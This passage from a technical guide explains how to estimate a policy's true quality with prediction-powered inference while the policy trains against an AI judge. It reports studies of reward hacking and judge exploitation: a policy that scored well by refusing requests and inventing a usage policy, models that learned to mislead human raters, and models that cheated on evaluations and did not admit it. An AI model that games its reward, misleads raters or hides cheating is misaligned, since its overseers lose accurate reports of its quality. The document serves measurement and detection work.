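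### Correlation within and across prompts

So far we have assumed that every prompt is equally hard. In practice, some prompts get good answers from almost any model, and a judge that gives those prompts' answers high scores can correlate fairly well with gold quality even if it can't tell a good answer from a bad one to the same prompt.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared a judge's scores with reference labels on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four answers each. The correlation was 0.47 over all the answers together (the *pooled* correlation) but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the highest-scoring answer gained only 21% as much over a random choice as perfect selection would have, partly because the judge's scores were coarse and tied in 67% of comparisons. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking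 the judge to compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement from 21% to 61%.

Optimization can widen the difference between the pooled correlation and the correlation within prompts. Suppose that a prompt's difficulty shifts Y and F by the same amount, and that these shifts account for 27% of the variance of each. With Landesberg's within-prompt correlation of 0.27, the pooled correlation is then 0.47, as in the data. If everything is normally distributed and the policy keeps the answer with the highest F out of 16 for each prompt, the within-prompt correlation falls to 0.15, while the pooled correlation rises slightly to 0.48.

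A team that watched only the pooled correlation would see no deterioration. That correlation is the right one to watch when estimating one policy's average quality, because its square, ρ², determines how many labels the proxy saves. But the signal for further training comes from differences between answers to the same prompt, and that signal has become much weaker. The proxy also helps less in paired comparisons of two policies, because subtracting one answer's score from the other's removes the effect of the prompt.

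In the example, the old regression line also overpredicts the gain in quality, although the selection used only F. It predicts a rise of 0.71 standard deviations, but the actual rise is 0.41. The line's slope of 0.47 comes mostly from differences between prompts, while selection operates within prompts, where the slope is 0.27.

### Gao's experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how gold quality changes as a policy is optimized against a reward model. Human labels would have cost too much for so many measurements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human labellers. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models, by best-of-n selection or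 reinforcement learning, and used the large model to compute the gold scores.

They measured the amount of optimization by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which describes how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the initial policy's. For best-of-n selection it is log k − (k − 1)/k, or 1.8 for k = 16. With d for the square root of the divergence, these formulas fitted the change in the average gold score:

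best-of-n selection: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and on the method of optimization. In both formulas, α governs the early gains and β the later losses. Under best-of-n selection, gold quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of k up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with k up to 60,000.

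Overoptimization was less severe when the reward model was larger or had more training data. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. A larger policy did not overoptimize more than a smaller one. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point had about the same effect on gold quality as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

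They also derive the harmless case above. When a proxy adds independent normal noise to the true quality, expected quality rises in proportion to the proxy score, by half a point for each proxy point if quality and noise have equal variances. Optimizing harder therefore never lowers expected quality. Quality did fall in the experiments, so the proxies must have made errors of another kind. Gao and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data.

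The main limitation is that the gold standard was a model, so the experiments can't capture ways in which human raters' labels differ from what people really want. Errors that the two reward models share would also not show up as a loss of quality. Gao and colleagues also tracked average scores, which show the growing gap but don't measure ρ².

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with public models and made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between human raters. Overoptimization appeared again. Taking the lowest score from five reward models prevented it under best-of-n selection, and also under reinforcement learning when combined with a small KL penalty.

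### The shape of the curve

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways gold quality can change under best-of-n selection and similar methods: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper presents a theorem that any bounded, non-negative measure of quality has at most one turning point as k grows.

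The theorem is too general, because quality in the table of exploits above rises, falls and then rises again. This would still happen if the ratings had an upper limit and adding a constant made them all positive. The single turning point is guaranteed if average gold quality, plotted against the proxy score, changes direction at most once. A team can't check that condition in a range of scores where it has no labels, so it shouldn't use the curve it has seen so far to predict what further optimization will do.

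Even a small share of wrong scores can matter when they are among the highest. In one test by Khalaf and colleagues, the proxy was exactly right except among its top-scoring outputs, where better outputs got lower scores. When this region covered 5% of outputs, sometimes keeping a lower-scoring output gave about 10% higher quality than always keeping the top-scoring one, for k of about 50 or more.

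### Reward hacking as a breakdown of correlation

*Reward hacking* commonly means exploiting a proxy's flaws. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define it using correlation. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. This definition excludes cases where the proxy was poor from the start and cases where the true reward improved less than hoped.

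In one of the five test environments, self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and the proxy is the average speed of traffic. Under normal driving, higher speeds go with shorter journey times. A policy trained to maximize speed blocks the motorway's entrance ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. In another environment, a language model is trained against a small reward model, and a larger one provides the true reward. The median true reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2 when training had no penalty for moving away from the base policy. In all five environments, the proxy correlated positively with the true reward under the base policy, but the correlation broke down after optimization.

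Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much a correlation of ρ under the base policy guarantees. If "gain" means the change in an average, measured in the base policy's standard deviations, then

gain in Y ≥ (1/ρ) × (gain in F − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²))

Here χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*, another measure of how far the policy has moved. For best-of-n selection with continuous scores, it equals k²/(2k − 1) − 1.

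With the harmless example's initial correlation of 0.71, the formula guarantees that keeping the best of 8 outputs raises quality by at least 0.2 standard deviations. For the best of 16, it guarantees only that quality falls by no more than 0.2, although quality in the example rises by 1.25. The guarantee is this weak because it must hold for every proxy with the same initial correlation, including some with serious flaws at the top of the range. A good correlation before training is therefore weak evidence about what happens after even moderate optimization.

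The proxy's correlation with gold quality is no evidence about outputs that the base policy never produces. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that the correlation doesn't limit how bad such outputs can be.

### Measurements during training

Few researchers have measured the correlation directly at successive stages of training, and the two clearest sources of evidence use a model as the gold standard.

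Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, found that the correlation between proxy and expert scores fell during training, and that it tended to fall faster for proxies that were easier to exploit. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with another copy of Qwen3-8B as the proxy and Claude Opus 4.1 in place of a human expert. In a second task, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for research experiments. They calculated the correlation within each prompt and averaged it over prompts.

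The correlation was an imperfect warning, because late in some runs it was still positive while the expert's scores were already falling. In theory, if a small training step against the proxy makes each output more or less likely in proportion to its score, a positive correlation within prompts means that the step should also raise true quality. Real training steps only approximate that proportional change. Tracking the correlation also takes many labels, and Ye and Benton needed on the order of 1,000 expert ratings to measure it cleanly.

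In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) measured a reward model's accuracy on the current policy's own summaries of online posts. Under standard training, accuracy fell towards chance level (50%) as the policy moved away from its starting point. They kept accuracy at around 60% by giving less weight in training to outputs for which a small change in the reward model would reverse the direction of the update. For pairs of answers with normally distributed scores and ratings, an accuracy of 60% corresponds to a correlation of 0.31 within prompts, or a ρ² of about 0.1.

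Other recent experiments report only averages, which show a growing gap between proxy and gold scores. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy was trained on medical questions, with a judge grading its answers against a list of criteria. The gold scores came from separate test questions. Gold quality peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising, to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy's rating from its own reward model rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The two scales aren't comparable, so only the directions of the changes can be compared.

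In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), the true reward was exact, so the result doesn't depend on a second model's judgment. After 150 steps of training against a verifier with a deliberate flaw, the policy's average score from the verifier was 0.940, but its true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training against the exact reward for the same number of steps instead raised the true reward to 0.871.

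Together these results leave little doubt that the average gap can grow large. They also support a falling correlation within prompts, but this evidence comes from far fewer experiments. None of the results includes the pooled correlation with human ratings throughout training, which a team would need to predict how many human labels PPI will save.

### Does PPI fail gracefully?

Even if ρ² falls to zero, a power-tuned estimate is about as precise as one from the labels alone, so the team loses little more than what it spent on the judge's scores. A negative correlation is still useful. In the exploit example at k = 1,000, the correlation of −0.53 gives a multiplier of 1.39.

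This depends on estimating λ from the current policy's labels. The best λ in the harmless example was 0.5. If the team used that value at k = 1,000 in the exploit example, the estimate would still be unbiased, but its variance would be 3.4 times that of an estimate from the labels alone. Fixing λ in advance can protect the interval when labels are scarce, but it is risky for a policy that has been training against the proxy.

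On a more pessimistic reading, the savings vanish when the team most needs to check its policy. How serious this is depends on the kind of error. With harmless errors, as shown above, the standard error doesn't change at all. With exploits it grows, because the exploits add differences in quality that a linear correction explains poorly. These are the numbers of labels needed for a standard error of 0.05 in the exploit example, with a large pool:

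| k | Power-tuned PPI | Labels only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 210 | 400 |
| 16 | 264 | 271 |
| 100 | 308 | 358 |
| 1,000 | 533 | 740 |

A team that planned for 210 labels based on the original policy would need two and a half times as many at k = 1,000. Without PPI, it would need 740. A label budget based on an earlier ρ² can therefore be far too small, which is a reason to buy more labels and keep using PPI.

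Under either reading, a small labeled sample can also miss the exploit entirely. At k = 16, 1.6% of outputs contain the exploit, so a sample of 30 labeled outputs has a 62% chance of including none of them. The estimated correlation and λ would then look normal, and the interval would be too narrow.

### Refitting the reward model

If the correlation falls because the policy has moved away from the outputs on which the reward model learned, the team can collect labels on current outputs and train the reward model again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose that the team splits a total distance d into m equal rounds and refits the reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the total gain is

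m × (d/m) × (α − β × log(d/m)) = d × (α − β × log d + β × log m)

Refitting therefore adds β × d × log m to the gold score. It reduces the losses that β describes but not the part of the proxy's error that lowers α, such as independent noise. Gao and colleagues did not test this formula, and it must break down when the rounds become very short.

In Ye and Benton's experiments, the results depended on how the proxy was refitted. They first tried changing only the proxy's instructions, by adding a scoring guide or examples based on the expert's latest feedback. On the stories, after 350 training steps, this generally did not restore the correlation to its initial level. These methods achieved at most about 35% of the improvement that came from training directly on the expert's scores.

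Fine-tuning the proxy on the expert's written feedback worked much better. For the stories, it achieved about 80% of the possible improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert ratings than direct training, and all of it with 3 times fewer. The written explanations were important, because when the proxy learned only from the expert's numerical scores, each refit sharply raised the correlation, but the correlation and the expert's scores both fell again within a few hundred steps. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

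Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refit the reward model without new labels. They reuse the original comparisons but give more weight to those the current policy is more likely to produce. On a summarization task judged by a second reward model, this raised a small model's win rate against the reference summaries from 63% to 74%.

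Reweighting probably accounts for only part of the improvement. Exact weights would vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001, which brings even extreme weights close to 1. They also changed the KL penalty to keep the policy near its previous version instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, standard training had a win rate of 59.6%, and changing the penalty alone increased this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two. Reweighting also can't train the reward model on exploits that are absent from the original comparisons.

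Refitting the proxy on new labels can raise its correlation with gold quality, but this takes many more labels than PPI does. In Ye and Benton's lightest fine-tuning setup for the stories, the proxy needed 3,000 expert ratings initially and 1,500 more for each update. At the oncologists' price used earlier, $125 per rating, each update would cost $187,500, while 200 labels to estimate the policy's quality would cost $25,000. The team can use the same ratings for both purposes only if it cross-fits the reward model.

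## Using the estimate during training and knowing what it misses

A team that trains against a proxy needs a fresh estimate at each *checkpoint*, a copy of the policy saved after a certain number of training steps. The procedure is the same every time:

1. Draw prompts at random from the kind the policy will meet in use, leaving out any it has trained on.
2. Have the current policy answer each prompt once.
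3. Score all the outputs with the same version of the judge.
4. Send a random subset to the raters, without telling them which checkpoint the outputs come from.
5. Compute the power-tuned estimate and its interval from these labels.
6. Record the rectifier, λ and ρ², along with the spread of the gold labels and the version of the judge.

The team can also choose the subset by active sampling, if it corrects for the labelling probabilities. It can use labels from earlier checkpoints for planning, but leaves them out of the estimate.

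Checkpoints have to be close together if the judge is easy to fool. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems. The only reward was the approval of an AI judge, which didn't see the correct answers. When a 1.5-billion-parameter judge supervised a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the judge's rate of rejecting wrong answers halved after about 19 steps, or some 1,200 outputs. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, this took about 26 steps. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, three of four runs ended before the rate had halved. A team that checked only every 100 steps would have missed the whole decline with the two smaller judges.

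### Three checkpoints

Suppose that at each of three checkpoints, the chatbot team labels 200 outputs and has the judge score 5,000 more. Raters again accept or reject each output they label. The labels have a standard deviation of about 0.48 at every checkpoint, and the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.30.

| Checkpoint | Judge's pool average | Average gold label | Rectifier | Correlation | λ | Estimate | Standard error |
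| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.62 | −0.07 | 0.7 | 1.08 | 0.631 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.66 | −0.14 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.652 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.63 | −0.24 | 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.633 | 0.033 |

At checkpoint 1 the judge averaged 0.69 on the labelled outputs, so the estimate is 0.62 + 1.08 × (0.70 − 0.69). The standard error comes from the formula for the smallest variance:

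√( (0.48²/200) × (1 − 0.49/1.04) ) = 0.025

The labels alone would give 0.034 at every checkpoint, and by checkpoint 3 the judge's scores barely improve on that. To match the precision it had at checkpoint 1, the team would need about 290 labels at checkpoint 2 and about 360 at checkpoint 3.

The judge's average rose by 18 points, while the estimate rose by 0.2. The 95% interval for the true change runs from about −8 to +8 points, so the team can rule out most of the judge's 18-point improvement. The team can't tell whether quality fell between checkpoints 2 and 3, because the 2-point difference has a margin of error of almost 9 points. Using the same prompts at each checkpoint may narrow the margin, but 200 labels are better suited to detecting a collapse than a slow decline.

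### Responding to the diagnostics

The rectifier moved from −0.07 to −0.24, a change of about four standard errors, so the judge now overrates the policy much more than before. The estimate already corrects for this, but the team should stop quoting the raw scores and read the labelled outputs that the judge passed and the raters rejected. If many of them share a feature, such as padding or a stock phrase, the training reward should probably be changed so that it no longer rewards that feature.

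A fall in ρ² is a reason to collect more labels only if the standard error also rises. ρ² can fall because the outputs have become more alike in quality, in which case the labels will be less spread out. It also varies by chance. With 200 labels, a drop in the correlation from 0.7 to 0.5 is about three standard errors, but a drop from 0.7 to 0.6 could easily be chance.

When the drop is real, the team can buy more labels, try another judge on the outputs it has already labelled, or stop using the judge. At checkpoint 3 the scores cost $5.20 at 0.1 cent each and are worth about eight labels, so they save money only if a label costs more than about 65 cents.

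λ needs more careful reading, since it falls both when the correlation falls and when the judge's scores spread out. A clearly negative λ, a sign that higher-scoring outputs are worse, is the most alarming value. If the same judge supplies the training reward, the team should pause training and look for an exploit.

If the estimate falls by more than its error, it makes sense to return to an earlier checkpoint and refit the reward model before continuing training.

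### A judge that is not the training reward

Training exploits the errors of whichever model supplies the reward. A *held-out judge*, which plays no part in training, seems to stay correlated with human ratings only slightly longer than that model does.

The most direct test comes from Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and learned from those judgments. Its pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou then had other judges score the answers from before and after training. Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) fell for all of them:

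| Judge | J before | J after | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 0.31 | 0.06 | 19% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.21 | 0.05 | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.36 | 0.10 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.27 | 0.08 | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.38 | 0.17 | 44% |

Every held-out judge kept a larger share of its J than the training judge, and the largest kept the most. But even Qwen3-14B's ρ² fell from about 0.10 to 0.03, so it would have saved almost no labels after training. Requiring three judges from different families to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers.

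Zhou deliberately made the problem severe by having the policy answer in a format that discouraged reasoning. When the policy could reason step by step, it was right 76–88% of the time, so the judge had fewer wrong answers to mark as correct and overstated the policy's accuracy by 9–13 points instead of 74.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against small judges that had learned from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. If the judges gave a score without reasoning first, the training reward rose while gpt-oss-120b's scores fell, as usually happens. If the judges reasoned first, gpt-oss-120b's scores rose too. This is more troubling, because an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy had raised its scores by learning to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add an assessment praising the refusal.

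This also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A team that relied on agreement between the training judge and a stronger held-out judge would have concluded that the training was very successful. Human raters would presumably have rejected most of these refusals, so the rectifier would have been very large.

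A held-out judge is mainly useful as an early warning. If its average score stalls while the training reward keeps rising, something is probably wrong, and the team can see this without collecting new human labels. If both rise, the team learns little. The team should also score the labelled outputs with both judges and record how well each correlates with the human labels, which requires only extra judge calls. Using the held-out judge's score to pick the best checkpoint also optimizes against that judge, though more weakly than training does.

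Changing the judging method may help more than changing the model. When Zhou told a judge to work out its own answer before using the policy's answer, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 72% to 1%. When Zhou used a judge of this kind as the training reward, that share stayed at zero throughout training. The method requires a judge that can solve the problem and answers that a program can compare exactly, so it suits mathematics much better than essays.

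### Looking many times

Each 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the truth, so with 20 checkpoints and separate labels for each, there is a 64% chance that at least one interval misses. A team that reacts to the first worrying result will probably react to a false alarm eventually. If the team knows in advance that it will look 20 times, it can divide the 5% by 20 and replace the factor 1.96 with 3.02, which makes every interval 54% wider. If the monitoring has no planned end, it needs *time-uniform* bounds, which hold at all times at once with the stated probability. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) uses such bounds with labels only. Its monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound on the current error rate exceeds the upper bound on the original rate plus a tolerance.

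*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds PPI to this monitor. At every time step, the monitor computes a PPI estimate from one new labelled item and 15 new unlabelled ones. The chance of it ever giving a false alarm stays below a limit that the team sets, however poor the judge is. The paper's default limit is 25%, which is high. The guarantee fails if λ depends on the current label, so the monitor sets λ using only the previous 60 steps.

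In a test with a language model, a small Qwen model answered exam-style questions that became harder at step 200. The average error rate since the start crossed the limit at step 280. The labels-only monitor raised its alarm at about step 530, after using about 250 labels since the crossing. The PPI version raised its alarm at about step 500, so it needed about 30 fewer labels. The alarm came earlier with a stronger judge, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 with a 3-billion-parameter judge.

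Part of the delay comes from monitoring the average since the start, in which early good results offset later bad ones. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 200 steps and then jumps to 30%. Even if the error rate at every step is known exactly, the running average doesn't pass 15% until step 267. A running average is acceptable for a deployed model that should stay the same. During training, the policy changes on purpose and the team wants to know how good it is now, so separate intervals for each checkpoint are more useful.

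### Has the policy changed, or the judge?

When a provider updates the judge, the effect can look like overoptimization. The estimate remains valid if the same version scores both the labelled sample and the pool, but the rectifier will still jump, and the team may attribute the jump to the policy.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with *anchors*, a fixed set of outputs with stored human labels that the current judge scores repeatedly. Because the outputs and labels stay the same, only a change in the judge can alter the average gap between its scores and the labels. Li's monitor works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever multiplying the stake by ten is at most one in ten. Large winnings are therefore evidence of a change, however often the team checks them.

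A second monitor of the same kind tracks the quality of new outputs, with a cheap judge scoring all of them and the strong judge scoring 30%. If only this monitor raises an alarm, Li's rule attributes the alarm to the product. If the anchor monitor also raises an alarm, either earlier or within the next 300 outputs, the rule attributes it to the judge.

Li tested this on streams of 1,200 outputs in which a change came after the first 300, with 200 anchors and one anchor scored for every five outputs. One change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which moved average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor detected it in all 60 runs on assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries, but detection was slow, typically taking about 500 outputs. The other change instructed the judge to grade more strictly, which made the product appear to get worse. The monitor correctly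 identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers and in all 120 on summaries.

The anchors have to detect a change in the judge before the monitor reacts to it. Li tested this by artificially lowering the judge's scores, using only 50 anchors and scoring one for every 20 outputs. In 48 of 60 runs on assistant answers, the monitor wrongly reported a change in the product when only the judge had changed. Li also tried what the paper describes as standard industry practice, an ordinary significance test repeated on a rolling window. It gave false alarms on 75% of the assistant-answer streams in which nothing changed, compared with 3% for the anchors.

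A team that evaluates separate checkpoints can use a simpler version. It keeps the 200 labelled outputs from checkpoint 1 and has the judge score them again each time, which costs 20 cents at 0.1 cent per score. If the judge's average rises from 0.69 to 0.73 by checkpoint 2, the judge is scoring the same outputs 4 points higher. That would explain 4 points of the rectifier's 7-point move, if the judge's update affects old and new outputs equally. The team needs only the old scores to detect the change, and it can use the human labels to check whether the new version of the judge is more accurate. This test misses an update that affects only a style the policy has recently adopted, so the team should add newer outputs to the set from time to time.

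Raters can change too, as they tire or as new people join. Mixing a few unmarked old outputs into each new batch would reveal this in the same way.

### Rare severe failures

An average gives little weight to rare events. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, listed a cheating rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The rate is the share of runs in which the model cheated to complete ordinary tasks as an agent, averaged over 25 scenarios. If a policy cheats in 0.8% of its outputs, the chance of finding no cheating in 100 randomly sampled outputs is 0.992¹⁰⁰, or 45%. With 200 outputs, it is 20%. The team would need to label about 370 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

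The failures would not show up in the estimate either. If raters reject those 0.8% of outputs and would otherwise have accepted them about as often as the rest, the average acceptance rate falls by half a percentage point, which is a tenth of the margin of error at checkpoint 1. Finding no failures among 200 labels is weak reassurance, because a failure rate of up to 1.5% is compatible with that result at the 95% level.

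Giving severe failures a very low rating doesn't solve this. If each one counted as a loss of 100 points, a failure rate of 0.8% would mean an average loss of 0.8 points, but with 200 labels the standard error would be 0.63 points. The team should estimate the failure rate separately and look for failures where they are likely to occur.

The judge can help find rare failures. Suppose 40 of 5,000 outputs are failures, and the judge flags 250 outputs, including 32 of the failures. Labelling 100 of the flagged outputs will turn up about 13 failures, enough to show that the problem exists and that the overall failure rate is probably at least 0.4%. The other eight failures are much harder to find, because labelling 100 of the 4,750 unflagged outputs has only a 15% chance of turning up even one. So a judge can help show that a policy has a rare fault, but the team can't use it to rule one out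 without knowing how many failures the judge misses.

A random sample provides very little information about how often a judge detects rare defects. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of a pool in which 2% of the items are defective. A random sample of 100 items contains about two defects, so missing one changes the judge's measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak's alternative is to sample each kind of item separately and reweight the results.

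The average over scenarios can also hide how the cheating is distributed. A rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that the model cheats occasionally in all of them, or that it cheats in 20% of runs in one and never in the others. A team that knows which situations are risky should sample them separately.

### When the policy persuades the raters

PPI treats human ratings as the truth, so if training makes the policy more persuasive without making it more accurate, the team gets a valid interval for how highly people rate the outputs rather than how accurate they are.

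Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained 7-billion-parameter models by reinforcement learning, with rewards meant to imitate human judgments. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to check it.

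Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 points but barely raised correctness. Among questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 points, from 41% to 65%, with the task-specific reward. The share of faulty programs they accepted rose by 18 points. The trained models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the few simple tests evaluators tended to try.

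Suppose a policy is wrong 40% of the time at each of two checkpoints, and raters accept all of its correct answers. If they accept 41% of the wrong answers at the first checkpoint and 65% at the second, approval rises from 76% to 86%. PPI would accurately estimate this ten-point gain in approval, and more labels would only narrow the interval around it. The diagnostics might not help either, because a judge misled by the same arguments as the raters will agree with them, so the rectifier can stay near zero and ρ² high.

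Those models are small by current standards, and the evaluators had little time. More recent evidence, including Zhou's experiment, concerns AI judges and agents but supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models often failed to admit it when questioned, so asking the policy whether it cheated can't replace checking. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that cheating could mislead users when success is hard to verify.

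The remedy is a better gold label. Wen and colleagues could measure the deception because three to five readers without a time limit had settled the answer to each question, and each programming problem came with 34 tests on average. A team can improve its own labels by using experts with enough time, raters who can run the code or look up the citations, and reference answers where they exist. It could also ask raters to answer the question themselves before they see the policy's answer. This worked for Zhou's judges, but that is weak evidence of how well it would work for people.

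Better labels cost more, so the team might collect them for only some of the outputs and treat the quick human ratings as another proxy. Suppose experts re-examine a random 50 of the 200 labelled outputs at checkpoint 3. They reject eight that the raters accepted and accept two that the raters rejected, so the raters' acceptance rate on this sample was too high by 6/50, or 12 points. The corrected estimate is 0.633 − 0.12 = 0.51, with a margin of about 12 points. The 50 expert labels alone would give a margin of 14, so the quick ratings add little here. But the expert labels reveal that the quick ratings are probably too high, which collecting more quick ratings could not.

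Tools also miss some failures, because a policy can learn to pass the tests without doing the task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses this by building opportunities to cheat into coding tasks so that a program can detect whether an agent has taken them. The labels then depend on neither human inspection nor an AI judge, but they cover only the planted cheats, so a team still needs people to read some outputs closely.
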